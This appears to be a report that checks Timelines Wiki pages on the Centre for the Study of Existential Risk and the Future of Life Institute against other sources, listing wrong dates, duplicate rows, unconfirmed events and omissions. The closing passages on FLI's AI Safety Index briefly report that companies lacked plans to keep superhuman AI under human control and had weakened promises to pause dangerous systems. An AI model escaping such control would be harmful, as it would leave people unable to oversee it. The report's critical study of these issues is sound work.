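| Mid-2021 | The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends a grant to CSER | AI safety timeline |

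The bill belongs in the list because CSER had founded a group of parliamentarians focused on future generations, and that group advised on the drafting. CSER also says the campaign drew on its research, but this is its own account of its influence. A history that continued to 2026 would have to cover how the centre's work was funded after the 2019 grants ran out.

The AI safety timeline and CSER's page have no CSER event in common, so they can't contradict each other. But the AI safety timeline's launch date for CSER, July 2013, is doubtful. Its first footnote is a November 2012 news story about the university's plan to launch the centre the following year, which supports 2013 but not July. The second is an undated link to CSER's website. EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* gives 2012 as the founding year. Both years could be right if the founders announced the centre in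 2012 and opened it in 2013, and the two events would be better listed in separate rows.

Neither page identifies Tallinn as a co-founder of CSER, although the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* names him alongside Price and Rees. Tallinn was one of the two donors in the round that included the 2021 grant, so some of that money may have come from one of the centre's founders.

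## What does the page on the Future of Life Institute record, and how accurate is it?

The page on FLI has 50 rows, almost as many as the other four pages put together, and covers March 2014 to December 2024. At first sight it is the most careful of the five, because it gives criteria for 17 types of event, which Rice's four pages lack, and lists four sample questions that a reader might use the table to answer.

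One sample question is how FLI has contributed to policy recommendations on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. No row in the table covers a recommendation on biotechnology, and the only row mainly about nuclear weapons is for a conference at MIT in April 2016.

The page also gives a yearly count, below the table, of the works on Google Scholar that mention the institute. The count rises from 111 in 2015 to 587 in 2020, falls to 511 in 2022 and more than doubles to 1,150 in 2023. FLI published its open letter calling for a pause in AI development that year, which probably explains most of the jump. The count includes works that mention FLI in passing or to criticize it, so it measures attention at best.

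### The events that other sources confirm

FLI held its first public event at MIT on 24 May 2014, a panel on the benefits and risks of future technology that the actor Alan Alda moderated. FLI's *Our history*, a chronology of 31 entries that runs to June 2024, also dates the event to May. It dates the founding to the same month, while Timelines Wiki dates it to March. FLI could easily have existed for two months before its first event.

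From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in Puerto Rico. Nate Soares of MIRI later described the conference as the point when academics began to take the risks of AI seriously. It produced an open letter calling for research on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were among those who signed it. A twelve-page document accompanying the letter set out research priorities.

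Musk then gave $10 million for research of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) confirms the dates in both rows about the grants. FLI asked for proposals on 22 January, invited some applicants to submit full versions by 17 May, and announced the results on 1 July. It awarded $7 million to 37 projects, including Kaj Sotala's. The timeline doesn't explain what happened to the other $3 million. FLI started a second grants program in 2018 that may have used some of that money, but the page has no row for it.

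Open Philanthropy's staff thought the conference had helped FLI raise private money, and that the call for proposals drew more strong proposals than expected. Open Philanthropy was also funding FLI, so its staff had a stake in the round, but they admitted to "some reservations" about FLI's next plans.

The Asilomar conference of January 2017 led to 23 principles for developing AI safely and for everyone's benefit. Timelines Wiki dates the conference to 5–8 January and FLI to 3–8 January, a minor difference. Both date California's endorsement of the principles to 30 August 2018. But Timelines Wiki describes the state as incorporating ethical considerations into its policymaking, while FLI describes only legislation "in support of" the principles, and such legislation need not change what anyone has to do.

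The best-known event on the page is the March 2023 letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. These events make a reasonable short history of FLI.

### Where the page contradicts itself

The page lists two events twice. One is the January 2019 conference in Puerto Rico on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking. Its second row is out of chronological order, after a row for March. The other is a March 2019 campaign about deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings of people. The 50 rows therefore cover 48 events, and the duplicates inflate the count for 2019, which has 11 rows.

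The page is also inconsistent about the pause letter's date. The letter's own row is dated 29 March 2023, but two later rows imply 22 March. In one, FLI comments on 22 September 2023 as the six months run out, and in the other it marks the letter's anniversary on 22 March 2024. A footnote in InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* cites a 29 March *New York Post* story about the letter. Perhaps FLI dated the letter a week before the press reported it, but this isn't in the timeline.

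The criteria don't fit the table very well either. Seven event types, covering nine rows, have no criterion. FLI's work with other groups comes under "Collaboration", which has a criterion, and "Research Collaboration" and "Partnership", which don't, so a reader who sorts by event type will find these rows in three places.

The page has a criterion for "Video Release" but no rows of that type, although its big picture table mentions "Slaughterbots". In this eight-minute film from November 2017, swarms of tiny drones use face recognition to find and kill political opponents. FLI counts more than 100 million views across the channels that posted it. The table also mentions that FLI took part in the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which has no row either.

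The gap is largest for awards. The criteria cover "all awards given by FLI", and the main one is the Future of Life Award, for people who did a great deal of good and got too little recognition. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists sixteen winners from 2017 to 2022, but only Matthew Meselson, who won in 2019, has a row. The page omits the first winner, Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who helped avert nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the second, Stanislav Petrov. It also omits the 2020 and 2021 winners. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Future of Life Award*, the 2020 winners, Viktor Zhdanov and William Foege, contributed to eradicating smallpox, and the three winners in 2021 helped protect the ozone layer.

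### Testing the doubtful rows

The table gives results for 13 events. "Not found" means that neither FLI's own history nor any other source cited in this section has a matching event.

| Event on the page | Date on the page | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop on interpretable machine learning, Montreal | 9 December 2016 | Date confirmed, city wrong |
| Open letter to the United Nations on autonomous weapons | June 2017 | Not found |
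| Deepfake campaign | March 2019 | Not found |
| Award to Matthew Meselson | 18 November 2019 | Award confirmed, date wrong |
| "Global AI Safety Summit" | October 2020 | Not found |
| Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* | 22 November 2020 | Book confirmed, date wrong |
| $5 million in research grants | September 2021 | Not found |
| "International Conference on AI and Human Values" | July 2022 | Not found |
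| "AI Safety Consortium" | October 2022 | Not found |
| "AI Accountability Network" | October 2023 | Not found |
| "Realizing Aspirational Futures" grants | 14 February 2024 | Confirmed |
| Proposals for the Seoul summit | 21–22 May 2024 | Proposals confirmed, influence not found |
| "Global AI Safety Index" | December 2024 | Month confirmed, name and subject wrong |

The page's largest dating error is for *Life 3.0*, which it places more than three years too late. Knopf Doubleday's *Media Center* gives the publication date as 29 August 2017. The error affects the order of events, because the book came out in the same year as the Asilomar conference, not after a decade of growing interest in AI. The workshop took place at NIPS, a large machine learning conference, and the program lists its location as a Barcelona hotel (NIPS, 2016).

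The page dates Meselson's award seven months too late. Gronlund (2019) reported in *Dr. Matthew Meselson Wins 2019 Future of Life Award* that Meselson received the $50,000 prize on 9 April 2019 at a conference in Boulder, Colorado. Meselson was a driving force behind the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and FLI held the ceremony on the eve of the Convention's anniversary.

The letter to the United Nations is harder to judge, because FLI's history lists no such letter in 2017. It does list a July 2017 campaign in which FLI gathered 3,700 scientists behind a treaty to ban nuclear weapons, and a June 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which more than 5,000 people and organizations have signed. The timeline has no row for either event. FLI may well have co-signed a letter in 2017, but the month is unconfirmed.

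The last row describes a "Global AI Safety Index" that assesses nations on how well they have adopted ethical AI practices, but FLI's index actually grades companies. Hardin (2024), in *AI Safety Index Released*, announced on 11 December 2024 that seven outside experts had graded Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI in six categories, including risk assessment, governance and strategy for existential safety. The experts concluded that none of the six companies had an adequate plan for keeping AI under human control if it came to exceed human intelligence.

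The footnote to that row is titled "Global AI Safety Index Launch" and has a retrieval date of 16 November 2024. FLI released the index 25 days later, so the footnote can't refer to a report of the launch.

The row on Seoul probably overstates FLI's influence. The South Korean and British governments held a summit on AI safety there in May 2024, and Timelines Wiki says FLI's proposals "significantly" shaped the resulting declaration. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2024 Annual Report* (2026) says only that FLI published recommendations beforehand. Elsewhere in the report, FLI takes some credit for the European Union's AI Act, so it would probably have said so if its proposals had shaped the declaration too.

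### The events missing from FLI's own history

FLI's own history is selective. For 2022 it lists only one event, Tegmark's testimony to the European Parliament, so the absence of a conference and a consortium from that year is weak evidence that they didn't happen.

The 2020 summit is more doubtful. According to the page, it united "global stakeholders" to discuss how to develop AI responsibly. FLI's history has three entries for 2020, including a short fiction contest that FLI co-hosted, but it doesn't mention the summit, which would be an odd omission. Other accounts of FLI's main conferences also list none between Puerto Rico in 2019 and New Orleans in 2026. For October 2023, FLI lists Tegmark's appearance at a forum that US senators held on AI and an open letter with the youth group Encode Justice, but nothing resembling an accountability network. An editor could check all four further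 by searching FLI's site for each name.

These four are part of a wider mismatch between the timeline and FLI's history. For 2020 to 2022, the timeline has 12 rows and FLI's history has six entries, and only the entries on grants plausibly match. FLI records a $25 million grants program starting in 2021. The $5 million on the page could be a first round of that program, though no source confirms it.

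Seven of the nine events the page lists for 2019 don't appear on FLI's history and award pages. The most surprising absence is a partnership with OpenAI, DeepMind and other labs to develop shared safety protocols, which FLI would have had strong reason to publicize.

The deepfake campaign is similar. FLI launched a Campaign to Ban Deepfakes in January 2024, with partners including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and wanted to hold everyone in the "supply chain" of a deepfake liable for it. The page has no row for this campaign but has two for a deepfake campaign in 2019. Perhaps FLI ran a smaller campaign that year that it no longer lists.

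Only about eight of the 31 entries in FLI's history have a clear match on the page, and five of those are from 2018 or earlier. The page is most reliable on FLI's first few years, when there were fewer events and outsiders wrote about most of them.

### What the page leaves out

The page's most serious omission is Vitalik Buterin's 2021 donation to FLI of cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. Buterin co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. His donation was more than sixty times the size of Musk's, which the page does record.

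According to its accounts, FLI spent $17.4 million in 2024, almost half of it on grants, and had an income of about $85,000. It paid the difference from its endowment, which it funded with part of Buterin's gift. Without this information, a reader can't tell how FLI paid for its later campaigns or why it no longer needed to raise much money.

The page also omits smaller donations, including two grants from BERI in 2017 and four from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists those four as general support grants from 2017 to 2020, worth $626,000 in all. None of these grants is large next to Buterin's gift, but they were useful sums for FLI before 2021.

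The page also includes almost nothing that FLI would be embarrassed to publish, though the wiki's editors want rows that an organization would leave out of its own history. It omits a January 2023 report in the Swedish magazine *Expo* that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark replied that FLI had learned of the newspaper's positions only during later checks and had then withdrawn the offer immediately. The row on the pause letter is just as one-sided. It describes a "global conversation" but omits the criticism from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, whose paper the letter had cited. Mitchell objected that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and that ignoring the harms AI was already doing was a privilege.

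The page ends in 2024, and even for that year it omits some of FLI's most visible work. In January, FLI and The Elders, a group of former world leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, published an open letter on long-term threats that nearly 4,000 people signed. In April, representatives of 144 states attended a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons, where Jaan Tallinn gave the opening speech. FLI also spent much of the year supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed.

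FLI's aims have become more ambitious since its 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. In March 2026 FLI organized the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose backers ranged from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader to the conservative commentator Glenn Beck. More than a million people had signed the declaration by September.

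The index has also continued. Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) covered an edition that gave Meta, DeepSeek and xAI some of the worst possible grades for existential safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the reviewers were grading nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their systems became too dangerous.

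There are reasons to be cautious about these grades. The three companies that failed were among the four that didn't answer FLI's survey, so the reviewers had less information about them. Mistral complained that the method penalizes companies that release their models for others to modify. Several reviewers are also prominent critics of the industry who share FLI's worries about advanced AI.
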